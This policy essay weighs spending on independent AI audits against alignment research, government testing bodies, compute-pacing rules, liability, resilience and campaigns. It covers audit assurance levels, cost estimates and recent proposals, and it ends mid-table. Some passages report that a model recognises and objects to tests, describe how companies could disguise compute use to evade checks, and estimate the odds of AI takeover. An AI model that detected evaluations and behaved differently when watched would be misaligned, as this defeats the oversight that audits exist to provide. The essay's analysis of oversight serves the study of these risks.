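Funders' budgets are hard to divide into research and audits. Coefficient Giving, the large charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, supports technical safety research, AI governance and policy, and programmes that bring new people into the field. In early 2025 it invited proposals for technical research and expected to spend about $40 million on them within five months. It separately invited proposals for better tests of what models can do. A funder might class work on such tests as technical research, but auditors need it too.

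Governments also combine testing with alignment research. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models, launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for outside researchers. Companies and charities contributed to the project, so not all of that money was taken from the institute's testing. Without the project, some of it might have gone to other research or stayed with the donors.

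In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Their proposal doesn't settle the choice between research and audits, because they included better ways of evaluating AI among the research problems the money should address.

### Getting research into use

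Alignment research protects people only once a company uses it, and Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks show how much work that can take. Researchers developed classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. According to Karnofsky, other staff then had to build them into live products, keep them fast and cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and decide who should be exempt. Partners that sell access to Anthropic's models had to run the same classifiers. Many of the people whose help was needed had other priorities, but the published requirement for these defences gave them a reason to cooperate.

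Documentation helped keep the safeguards in place. In 2025 Anthropic published a report on how they worked. When employees later considered loosening them, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. This is evidence in favour of written requirements and public reports, but it doesn't show that an outside auditor was necessary. An auditor would matter more at a company whose staff didn't believe in the requirement, or whose managers felt free to ignore it.

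Audits can also improve the research. An outsider may question assumptions that a company shares with the methods it is testing. Mowshowitz reported that METR questioned the methods of an Anthropic Risk Report while agreeing that the risk was low. If Anthropic fixes the weaknesses, its next measurements will be better, even though METR's review didn't change the conclusion.

The earlier example shows why audits and alignment research can be worth more together. The audit brought no net gain without a repair. If the company skipped the audit and applied the $10 million repair to every model, it would prevent only $10 million of damage per model on average, so it would gain nothing either. With both, it pays for the repair only when the audit finds a fault, and gains $4 million per model after paying for the audit. This leaves out the cost of developing the repair, which the company could spread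 over many models.

Alignment research may also fail. Karnofsky thinks there is a real chance that people will come to understand the dangers of advanced AI well, perhaps with help from AI, but that they may end up with only an educated guess about the level of risk. In that case there might be no fix to fund, and the remaining protection would be to recognise a dangerous model and not release it. That would require tests that the model can't detect and a company willing to give up the revenue.

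## The case for spending on other kinds of governance instead

An auditor who finds a dangerous model can't stop the company from releasing it. Anthropic and OpenAI both promote outside evaluation, but they can limit what evaluators see or choose not to use them, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Some people who want more oversight would therefore fund other measures before company audits. They favour public bodies that test models, limits on the pace of development, laws that make companies pay for harm, or defences that protect people whichever model causes the harm. Some of these measures could replace audits, but others wouldn't work without auditors.

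### Government testing bodies

A government can employ its own experts to test models, so that the testers don't depend on company fees or donor grants. The testers can also draw on knowledge elsewhere in government. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency.

Mint's *AI oversight* puts the British institute's annual budget at about £66 million. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for its testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The US counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), gets $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's funding this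 year at about $15 million, including a federal loan, and reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

Neither the UK institute nor the American centre can order a company to change or withhold a model, but the UK institute still seems to achieve more. Transformer noted in July that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from the American centre. That comparison misses anything the American testers found and kept private. Money may not be the whole explanation, since the UK institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

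Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks the American centre will need close to $100 million a year, though his bill would give it $20 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In the earlier example of a $10 billion incident with a 2 percent chance of happening each year, an extra $90 million a year would have to lower that chance by 0.9 percentage points, or nearly half, to pay for itself. The centre may also struggle to hire. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte that people who can test these models can easily earn more in the private sector.

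The main objection is that publicly funded testers, though independent of companies, are subject to political control. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the centre still has no permanent head. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, and in October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring the centre more money. The centre's tests already seem to have little influence. It had just tested the model when the government imposed export controls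 on Mythos and Fable, but according to Transformer the president's advisers and several business leaders fought over the decision.

Government tests can replace the part of an audit that measures what a model can do. They can't show who approved a release, or whether the company left its safeguards switched on, unless the company also opens its records. A draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have the centre license private auditors and require each frontier company to have one. Companies would not have to follow the auditor's advice. Under that plan, much of the extra money for the centre would go towards making company audits more reliable.

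### Limits on pace

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. In August a forecasting group proposed ways for the United States to start alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four rules, each of which gives somebody something different to check:

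| Rule | What a company must do | What someone must check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all its computing power to serve outside customers | That no frontier training is going on |
| Compute shares | Give at least 70% to customers and 25% to published safety research | How the company divides its computing power, and whether it publishes the research |
| Older models for research | Use only models that finished training at least nine months ago to automate AI research | Which uses of a model count as AI research |
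| Risk ceiling | Keep existential risk below about 1% a month | How likely the company's plans are to end in disaster |

The compute shares would leave 5 percent for capability research, so a company that started from the split in Gan's model would have to cut that research by 90 percent. Gan reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. The safety share, a quarter of that, would be about $1.4 billion, enough for more than 400 of the $3.2 million audits in the earlier example. Some of this money already goes to safety, and the research would have value, but the rule would still cost companies far more than an audit.

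The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish the safety research because regulators would struggle to tell safety work from capability work. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would pay for the computing power and hand the results to its competitors. But companies won't want to use their best code and methods in experiments that everyone can read, so the research may be less relevant to the models that need it. The group would therefore start at about 5 percent, exempt some code, and raise the share once the arrangement seemed to work.

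All of this requires someone to see how a company uses its chips, and companies don't track this well themselves. Anthropic assesses its computing power in total rather than by workload. According to Gan, Anthropic's estimate that safety gets about 6 percent of research computing relies on best-effort labels for a single week. Companies could also cheat. A company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's own model, count the computing as serving customers, and then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would ban such purchases and training on customers' data, and would place auditors inside companies to check. It thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh, but it prefers auditors. Their job would be easier than a safety audit in one respect, because measuring computing power takes less judgment than deciding whether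 a model is safe.

The risk ceiling takes the most judgment to set. In the group's example, it would take 18 months at full speed to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover. The group thinks regulation could reduce that chance to around 40 percent without letting China overtake, which it converts into about 1 percent a month for each of three companies. Over 18 months, three companies at that ceiling would together produce a 42 percent chance of disaster, which roughly matches the group's figure. But if the slowdown stretched those 18 months to 30 and the companies stayed at the ceiling, the chance would be 60 percent, so the monthly limit needs to be combined with a limit on total risk.

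Even a risk ceiling of 1 percent a month is extraordinarily permissive. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and the proposed ceiling allows about 14,000 times that hourly risk. The AI Futures Project still prefers a ceiling to fixed compute shares, provided that assessors are competent. Most of the extra time from fixed shares comes early, when models are less dangerous and less useful for safety research, while a ceiling rewards a company for withdrawing a misaligned model or choosing a safer design. But the group expects companies to pressure the assessors and worries that a hostile government could use the assessors' judgments to punish a company it disliked. METR's existing risk reports don't contain the numerical estimates that a ceiling would require.

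The usual objection is foreign competition. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, says slowing down wouldn't stop America's adversaries, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The AI Futures Project replies that Chinese companies make much of their progress by copying American models and methods, so a slower American frontier would slow them too. Even so, national limits can gain only about a year, the time the project expects China to need to catch up.

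Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, questions whether countries gain by rushing to build superintelligence regardless of what their rivals do. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if a country builds it first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. Rushing makes sense if the rival is rushing. If the rival holds back, however, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, and the country may well prefer to hold back too. Each side then has to believe that the other is keeping its word, so an agreement would need inspectors. Carlsmith also warns that such agreements could concentrate power over AI or give up ground to authoritarian governments.

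### Liability and insurance

A government can make companies pay for the harm they cause and let them decide how to prevent it, instead of inspecting them. This needs no large public budget. Kupor told CNBC that existing product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws are part of the framework for holding AI developers accountable. In the earlier example, a company turned down a worthwhile audit because it would bear only a tenth of the damage. If it had to pay for all of the damage, it would buy the audit even if no rule required it.

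Insurance replaces a rare, enormous loss with a yearly premium. Suppose one company has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of damage in a year, and another has a 3 percent chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart must charge each $200 million just to cover its expected losses. The careful company then pays $100 million more than its risk justifies, and has little reason to stay careful. An audit that convinced the insurer of its lower risk could save the company that $100 million. Insurers would probably demand thorough audits, since they lose money when an auditor misses something.

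The worst harms are larger than anyone can pay for. A company with $5 billion in assets can't lose more than $5 billion, so it will ignore half of the damage from a $10 billion incident. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Insurers can't cover the whole gap. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* gives an example from cybersecurity, where Lloyd's of London has warned that losses from cyberattacks could go far beyond what insurers can absorb, and doesn't cover severe attacks by states.

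Liability should work better when the harm is serious but the damages can be paid, and when victims can show which model injured them and what its developer knew. That evidence is often in the company's own records, which auditors could help preserve. Kupor doesn't present the law as a substitute for audits. He also suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the ability to check compliance and enforce it.

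### Societal resilience

RAND (2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and recommends it as the central goal of AI policy. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that doesn't depend on every developer behaving well. An audit of Anthropic does nothing about an open-weight model whose safeguards somebody has removed, whereas a hospital that can restore its computers within hours is safer from attacks using any AI model.

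Resilience is the clearest substitute for audits, because it reduces the harm whether or not anyone has inspected the model. If the $10 billion incident has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, better defences that cut its damage to $3 billion save an average of $140 million a year. The audit that lowers the chance by 0.1 percentage points is then worth $3 million instead of $10 million, which is slightly less than it costs.

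Preparation can be cheap. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that preparing adequately for pandemics would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year. Yet governments have not carried out most of the recommendations that at least 11 high-level panels have made since 2009. AI as Normal Technology suggests that voters reward politicians for spending on relief but not on preparation.

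British spending fits the claim of neglect less well. The October package that gave the AI Security Institute an extra £120 million also included £165 million for defence against biological threats, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical computer systems, and £60 million for AI-based cyber defence. These total £295 million, about two and a half times the institute's share. The Budget added £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

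ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to resilience, but it isn't obvious what a sum like that would buy. ITPro asked more than 50 experts what AI resilience means, and they didn't agree. For a backup team, it means restoring data after an AI agent deletes it. For a governance team, it means having evidence to show regulators, which sounds much like an audit. Defenders also need to know what new models make possible before attackers do, and they learn some of that from evaluations. A backup system wouldn't help much against an AI that had already taken control.

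### Can campaigns use money that research can't?

The blog The Counterfactual makes a different argument for moving money away from research. The OpenAI Foundation holds $180 billion in equity and Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, but only a few thousand people work on AI risk. The blog argues that research can't absorb billions but media and political campaigns can, because the studios, advertisers and lobbyists already exist. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, for example, spent $1.1 billion. In 2025 the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying, while the CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety, spent $310,000.

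That gap is a good reason to think the next few million dollars of safety lobbying would be valuable, but a much weaker reason to think the next few billion would be. A campaign can always buy more advertisements, but the last ones may add little. If the value of campaigning rose with the square root of spending, a budget a hundred times as large would achieve only ten times as much. Opponents could also raise their own spending in response.

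Attention is also hard to buy. *The AI Doc*, a documentary with an Oscar-winning director, sold roughly 64,000 tickets in American cinemas. The Counterfactual attributes the low sales to distribution and points out that *The Social Dilemma* reached 100 million households through Netflix. But the biggest recent rise in attention to AI safety came from the resignation of an Anthropic engineer named Coxon, who warned that AI could destroy humanity. The safety community's eagerness to talk to reporters helped spread the story.

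Voters' priorities may also have changed since The Counterfactual made its case. It cites a spring 2026 poll in which AI ranked near the bottom of 30 issues. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll that November said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The two polls asked different questions, and someone who voted against a local data centre may have no opinion about superintelligence. Still, if many voters already care about AI, another advertisement adds less than it would have in the spring, and helping legislators write a workable law may add more.

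The claim that research can't absorb the money is also too strong. The Counterfactual itself quotes Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving, whose team roughly tripled both its staff and its grants in a year and judged that the impact per dollar stayed about the same. He describes a shortage of people to assess grants, which a funder can fix more easily than a shortage of good research. Much more could be spent on computing power. At Anthropic alone, a 25 percent share for safety would come to about $5.6 billion a year at the company's spending rate in the second quarter of 2026, although chips are only useful if enough researchers, human or AI, have good experiments to run on them. Carlsmith supports a large effort to restrain dangerous AI development but opposes giving up technical research to pay for it.

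A successful campaign would also create work for inspectors. If Congress required companies to give a quarter of their computing power to safety research, the $10 million centre would have to check whether they complied, or somebody would have to pay auditors to do it.

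## The case for paying for audits first

A company may say it devotes a quarter of its computing power to safety research, or that its safeguards stop people from getting help with bioweapons. Outsiders mostly can't check either claim. People who would fund audits first think this makes other safety spending less useful, because donors can't tell whether a company uses the research they fund, and rivals can't tell whether the company has slowed down.

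The argument for paying for audits first is that they would make the other spending more valuable. Brundage and colleagues give the fullest account of this view, though they don't rank audits above research or regulation and regard auditing as an addition to companies' own safety work and to the law. Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators that would be in greater demand if companies had more audits.

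### What auditors would examine

The proposed audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, behaviour the developer didn't intend, security failures, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every incident except those that did little harm or involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars. For each risk, auditors would check what the company claims. They would also compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice, because a company judged only on its claims could pass by claiming almost nothing.

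Auditors would assess the whole company, because a correct report on one model can still mislead. The company may use a less protected version internally, or loosen a filter after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help with them as part of a larger system with access to tools. Safeguards on the public product achieve little if a thief can copy the model and run it without them. So the auditors would also look at how the company uses its chips and who decides what to release.

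Publishing more information is not a full substitute for audits, even if it might be cheaper. Some details would help attackers get around safeguards, others are trade secrets, and many mean little to non-experts. The company also selects what it publishes. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, yet Amodei admitted in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Private information will probably matter more in future, since a company may keep its most dangerous models for internal use, where no customer or academic can test them.

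### Four levels of assurance

How much an audit can establish depends on how long it lasts and what the auditors can see. Brundage and colleagues call their four grades AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Written policies that staff ignore; undisclosed models |
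| 2: moderate | Months at least | More of the models' workings; samples of training records; interviews across departments | Careless practice; selective reporting of good test results | Deliberate concealment; faults in anything they didn't sample |
| 3: high | Several years | All models, relevant staff and safety decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
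| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat |

At level 1, auditors might conclude after three weeks that they had found no evidence that a model can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack, but they would rely on the company's word for much else. At level 2, they would repeat some of the company's tests, confirm that customers use the same model they examined, and check whether staff followed the release procedure. A level 4 audit would resemble an arms-control inspection, with physical tests of chips for tampering and rewards for employees who report hidden computing power.

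The paper recommends level 1 now for all frontier developers, including anyone within about a year of the best models. Level 2 is the next goal, for the leading companies only. The paper estimated that level 2 would become practical in early to mid-2026, level 3 perhaps in early 2027 and level 4 perhaps in late 2027. The dates for levels 3 and 4 depend on heavy investment soon. METR's current access at Anthropic goes well beyond level 1 but falls short of level 3 because METR has no access to the models' design.

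### Cost, auditors and payment

Brundage and colleagues guess, "with very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. They don't separate the auditors' fees from the cost of the company's staff time, which made up most of the $3.2 million in the earlier example. They would reserve the higher levels for cases where a mistaken audit would do serious damage or where the company has strong reasons to cut corners.

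When the paper appeared, it estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The paper argued that these organisations could probably expand enough to cover most developers at the lower levels, but could not immediately audit every developer at the highest level.

Charities and the audited companies pay for most of this work today. The paper lists other possible payers, including insurers, business customers, a regulator-run fund, and an industry-wide levy. It doesn't choose among them, but it rules out payment by the audited company at level 3 and calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

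### Finding the safety work that fails

Audits can improve other spending most simply by showing where it is wasted. Safety teams may face pressure to approve a model in time for launch, and outside auditors are freer to object. Auditors who work with several developers can also notice that a method has failed at one developer before the others rely on it.

Suppose a company divides $100 million a year equally among ten safety projects, and one of them has stopped working without anyone noticing. If auditors discover this, the company can move that project's $10 million to work that prevents $15 million of harm. A $3.2 million audit pays for itself if the auditors have more than about a 21 percent chance of finding the failure. At a company that spends a tenth as much on safety, the same discovery is worth $1.5 million, so the audit would cost more than the harm it prevented even if the auditors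 were certain to find the failure.

Large laboratories therefore have a much stronger reason than small ones to buy audits. But the calculation should count only the failures that the company's own staff would have missed or kept quiet about. The company must also be willing to stop a project that its managers have defended for years.

### Letting rivals trust each other

An audit could also make it safer for a company to slow down. Suppose two rivals are each deciding whether to delay a release to fix a safety problem. If both wait, each ends up $50 million better off than if neither does, because an accident at one would frighten away customers of both. The Three Mile Island accident set back the whole nuclear industry in this way. If only one waits, it loses $100 million and its rival gains $20 million.

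Let q be the probability that the rival waits. Waiting is the better choice when

50q − 100(1 − q) > 20q,

or when q is above about 77 percent. If each company is only 60 percent sure of the other, both go ahead. If audits raise that to 90 percent, both wait, and together they gain $100 million. No safety research or extra testing of their own models would have achieved this, since each company's problem was what it didn't know about the other.

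But the audit has to convince a suspicious competitor, and level 1 and 2 auditors assume the company isn't deliberately deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues concede that even level 3 would not satisfy someone who expects the company to exploit every chance to cheat. They have level 4 in mind for an agreement between the United States and China. So the argument about trust is strongest for audits that nobody can yet carry out. Embedded evaluators might provide part of the benefit sooner, since they need no new technology. Resident inspectors already do similar work in large banks and American nuclear plants.

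### Giving customers and insurers something to rely on

Without a shared audit, each business that wants to use a model has to investigate it alone. If 2,000 businesses each spend $10,000 on this, the total is $20 million, and an audit that halves the work saves them $10 million. The developer gains only if these customers buy more or pay more as a result. An audit might help the developer sell to governments, banks and hospitals. Audits would also help careful developers in general, because careless ones can currently make the same safety claims without paying for the safety work.

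Insurers need the same evidence to avoid overcharging careful companies. Brundage and colleagues hope that premiums based on audits will also give the public a rough measure of whether AI is becoming safer. But a developer that sells little to businesses, such as the paper's example, Safe Superintelligence Inc., has less reason to care what business customers think.

One audit may not bring all three benefits. A customer wants a quick, standard report that compares products, while a rival wants proof that the company isn't hiding anything. A review thorough enough for the rival could be too slow and expensive for the customer. Comparing the total of all three benefits with the price of one level 1 audit would therefore overstate the case for audits.

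### The White House accord

In September 2026, six companies made a four-part pledge called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator then assesses these controls. An independent board committee receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems. None of the four parts commits a company to spend computing power on safety research.

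The board committee matters because a finding is of little use unless it reaches someone who can delay a release. The accord specifies little else about the audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it is voluntary and names no common auditor or testing method. The companies are to work out standards among themselves, so a company could apparently comply by occasionally buying a short level 1 review. The text does allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

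### Amodei's proposals

Amodei had already asked for more than this in June. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory testing of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency or licensed private organisations would do the testing. The government could block a model that failed, or reverse its release, much as it can ground an unsafe aircraft.

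Anthropic previously supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results. Amodei says the dangers were too unclear in 2023 and 2024 to write good rules, so strict laws might have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks. He thinks this changed after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how much damage such models could do to computer security.

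Amodei (2026) extended the plan on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which named five principles for legislation. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it. Mandatory testing would still include a power to block releases, and evaluators with employee-like access would work inside each company. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to build its successors. The government could also stop the training of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities.

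Amodei thinks a voluntary system is too weak because a single company that abandons its promises can endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). His rules would leave liability law in place, so a company that passed its tests could still have to pay for harm. Others want stricter rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who would ban AI too powerful for people to control.

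Anthropic's first steps indicate how much time and staff such a programme would take. WPXI reported that the company has postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on later ones, much less than he wants the law to require. It has also moved more than 100 additional employees towards alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. The six-week delay probably cost Anthropic far more than any auditor would charge. Most of what the company gave up went to safety work rather than audits, so its example supports spending on both, even if that slows development.

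### Who chooses the auditor

Auditors who depend on the companies they examine have a reason to be lenient. The accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard showed how much harm this can do when a few large clients provide most of an auditor's income. A fixed fee doesn't solve the problem, because the auditor may still hope for more work next year.

Even evaluators that take no fee, such as METR, depend on the company for access. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers and had sought considerable control over what those reviewers could publish. Anthropic has since given up any veto over METR's findings. It can still remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can publicly dispute the removals. Evaluators with the lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

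Defenders of audits would ban lead auditors from owning shares in the company, make them disclose business ties and have someone other than the company pay them. These are reasonable answers to the problem of fees, although few studies have compared ways of paying auditors. They do less about the company's control over access. A company that can end access whenever it likes has influence even over an evaluator it doesn't pay, so a stronger remedy is a law like Amodei's that requires the company to let inspectors in.

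Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore hire a firm that helped design the controls under review. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does omit these rules.

### When a good report misleads

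A favourable report on a narrow question can persuade customers that a whole product is safe. The problem is worse when the model behaves well because it recognises the test. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the model openly objected to being tested, or refused to answer, about 13 percent of the time.

Auditors can also run out of time. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who welcomes METR's access but says "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In his experience, two auditors in a large organisation find real problems in the parts they reach, and nobody knows what is in the rest. He would judge the arrangement by whether Anthropic gives more evaluators access as its models improve.

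Brundage and colleagues respond that every report should state its assurance level, what the auditors left out and why. They also say its conclusions should lapse automatically when the company makes an important change. These rules would help a professional buyer, but the history of financial auditing is discouraging. Many people still believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, which auditors have never promised.

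### Too few people

If each of the accord's six signatories took in a team as large as METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 evaluators in total, which could be more than METR's entire staff in January. Teams of 30, which seem closer to what Krell has in mind, would take 180 people, a large part of the field at that time. Many of those people would have to leave other safety work.

A legal requirement can't be more effective than the organisation that carries it out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about another plan for mandatory testing, which would let a developer release its model if the government's testers missed their deadline. Without enough staff, the testers would delay a release but not prevent it. Requiring too many audits too soon could also encourage firms to produce quick, careless ones.

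The proposal is to train academics, who have many of the right skills, and to pair AI specialists with accountants and security firms that know how to inspect a company. That seems workable for levels 1 and 2. It also gives funders a reason to pay for auditors' training before a law creates the demand, even if they doubt the first few audits will find much.

### Standards before the science

Detailed rules may require tests that don't measure the danger, and companies may then train their models just to pass them. The rules may also take years to change while models change within months. Loose rules, however, let a company look for an auditor who will approve what it already does.

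Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals of audits fixed and let the methods change, under a body that inspects auditors and can remove their accreditation. The United States set up such a body for financial auditors after Enron. Brundage and colleagues also point out that many industries accepted strict oversight only after a disaster. American drug companies could sell medicines without prior approval until after one killed more than 100 people in 1937. If AI audits are delayed until the science is settled, a similar disaster could happen first.

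A bad test does more damage when the government can block models that fail it. In the earlier example with no known repair, an audit that never raised a false alarm was worth $3.2 million. If the audit also fails 5 percent of safe models, and the government blocks every model that fails, lost sales average $2.7 million per audit and reduce its value to $500,000. With the $10 million repair available, the same false alarms cost $450,000 and the audit is still worth $6.75 million. Blocking rules based on imperfect tests therefore do much less damage if a developer can repair a model and submit it again.

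## How much audits and compliance cost

The $3.2 million audit in the earlier examples is hypothetical. Published estimates range from a few hundred dollars for one automated test to €31 billion for a law, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the estimators counted. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists the costs of an outside review as reviewers' fees, internal resources, and the time of employees and managers. Few estimators also include the cost of delay.

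### Running the tests

A single automated test is cheap. Running one model once through SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real software problems, costs several hundred dollars, according to *EarlyEval* (2026), which uses costs recorded by a public leaderboard. A full run of ResearchGym, which tests whether AI agents can do AI research, can cost over $300 in model fees, and *ResearchGym* (2026) estimates that the graphics processor adds about $360. These figures cover computing but not salaries.

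Repeating tasks makes an evaluation more expensive. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that each agent attempts every task five times, for a total of 445 attempts. In 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on several benchmarks, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, or just under $2 each. Longer attempts cost disproportionately more. *Proof of Time* (2026) found that doubling the number of messages an agent could send often more than doubled its token use. Developing that one benchmark cost $11,364 in model fees.

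*The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the average price of running SWE-bench Verified has stayed roughly constant, but the price for some models has risen to thousands of dollars. That is a serious obstacle for a small university group, while the effect on an auditor depends on how many runs the audit includes. Testing five versions of a model on twenty benchmarks, at $5,000 a run, would cost $500,000, which is about what Brundage and colleagues guess for an entire level 1 audit.

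*EarlyEval* proposes saving on evaluations by stopping a model's attempt at a task once its outcome is predictable. This works for ranking models by skill but seems riskier in a safety audit, where the behaviour that matters may appear only at the end of a long task.

### Running an evaluator

In 2024 the Audacious Project, a charitable funding programme, directed about $17 million to METR, which relies on donations. METR had 21 to 50 staff in January 2026. If each cost $400,000 a year in pay, computing and overheads (an assumption, not a published figure), METR would need between $8.4 million and $20 million a year. On the same assumption, its six people at Anthropic would cost $2.4 million a year, excluding the time of the Anthropic employees who deal with them.

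Governments sometimes budget much less. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated that the AI Office would need 53 more people, mostly to supervise at least 230 AI systems and up to 100 more built into large online platforms. These staff would cost about €3.2 million a year at the €60,000 each that the Commission assumes for national officials. The office would struggle to hire experienced frontier evaluators at that rate.

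### What the EU expected its AI Act to cost

The most detailed estimates are for a different kind of oversight, the EU's AI Act, which places many of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that decides who gets into a school. Most of these systems are far smaller than a frontier model. Before proposing the law in April 2021, the European Commission hired the think tank CEPS and two consultancies to estimate its cost. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, used the example of a system that costs €170,000 to build.

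The estimate used a method from Germany's statistical office, which involves listing every task a rule creates, assigning each a number of minutes, and multiplying the total by an hourly wage. The tasks came to 343 hours, which at €32 an hour is €10,977. Security testing, extra data and a fifth of a full-time employee brought the yearly total to €29,277, or 17 percent of the system's value. The largest item was making the system robust and accurate, at €10,733.

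Most experts at the study's workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for people who work on AI. At €100 an hour for the same tasks, the total would be about €52,600, or 31 percent of the system's value. But companies already do some of this work without a law requiring it, and Renda and colleagues expected existing practice and growing experience to cut the cost by about 36 percent by 2025.

A company might also need a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for controlling how it develops products. The study estimated that setting one up and certifying a first product would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and that maintaining the system would cost €71,400 a year. These numbers came mainly from one expert at Philips, who based them on a medical-device company with 100 employees. Six of the 11 people who answered a workshop survey found them the most realistic estimates.

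Only about a third of the set-up cost would go to outside auditors and reviewers. The rest would pay for building the procedures, training staff and writing documents. The total excludes outside legal advice and the cost of entering the market late, which Renda and colleagues call a major opportunity cost but don't estimate.

### Why the critics' total was so much higher

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimated that compliance would cost €100 million to €500 million by 2025, and that checks on compliance would add another 2 to 5 percent of investment in high-risk AI. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, started from the same underlying study as the Commission but calculated much higher costs of €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years.

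| Estimate for the EU in 2025 | Share of AI covered | Compliance cost as a share of investment in it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
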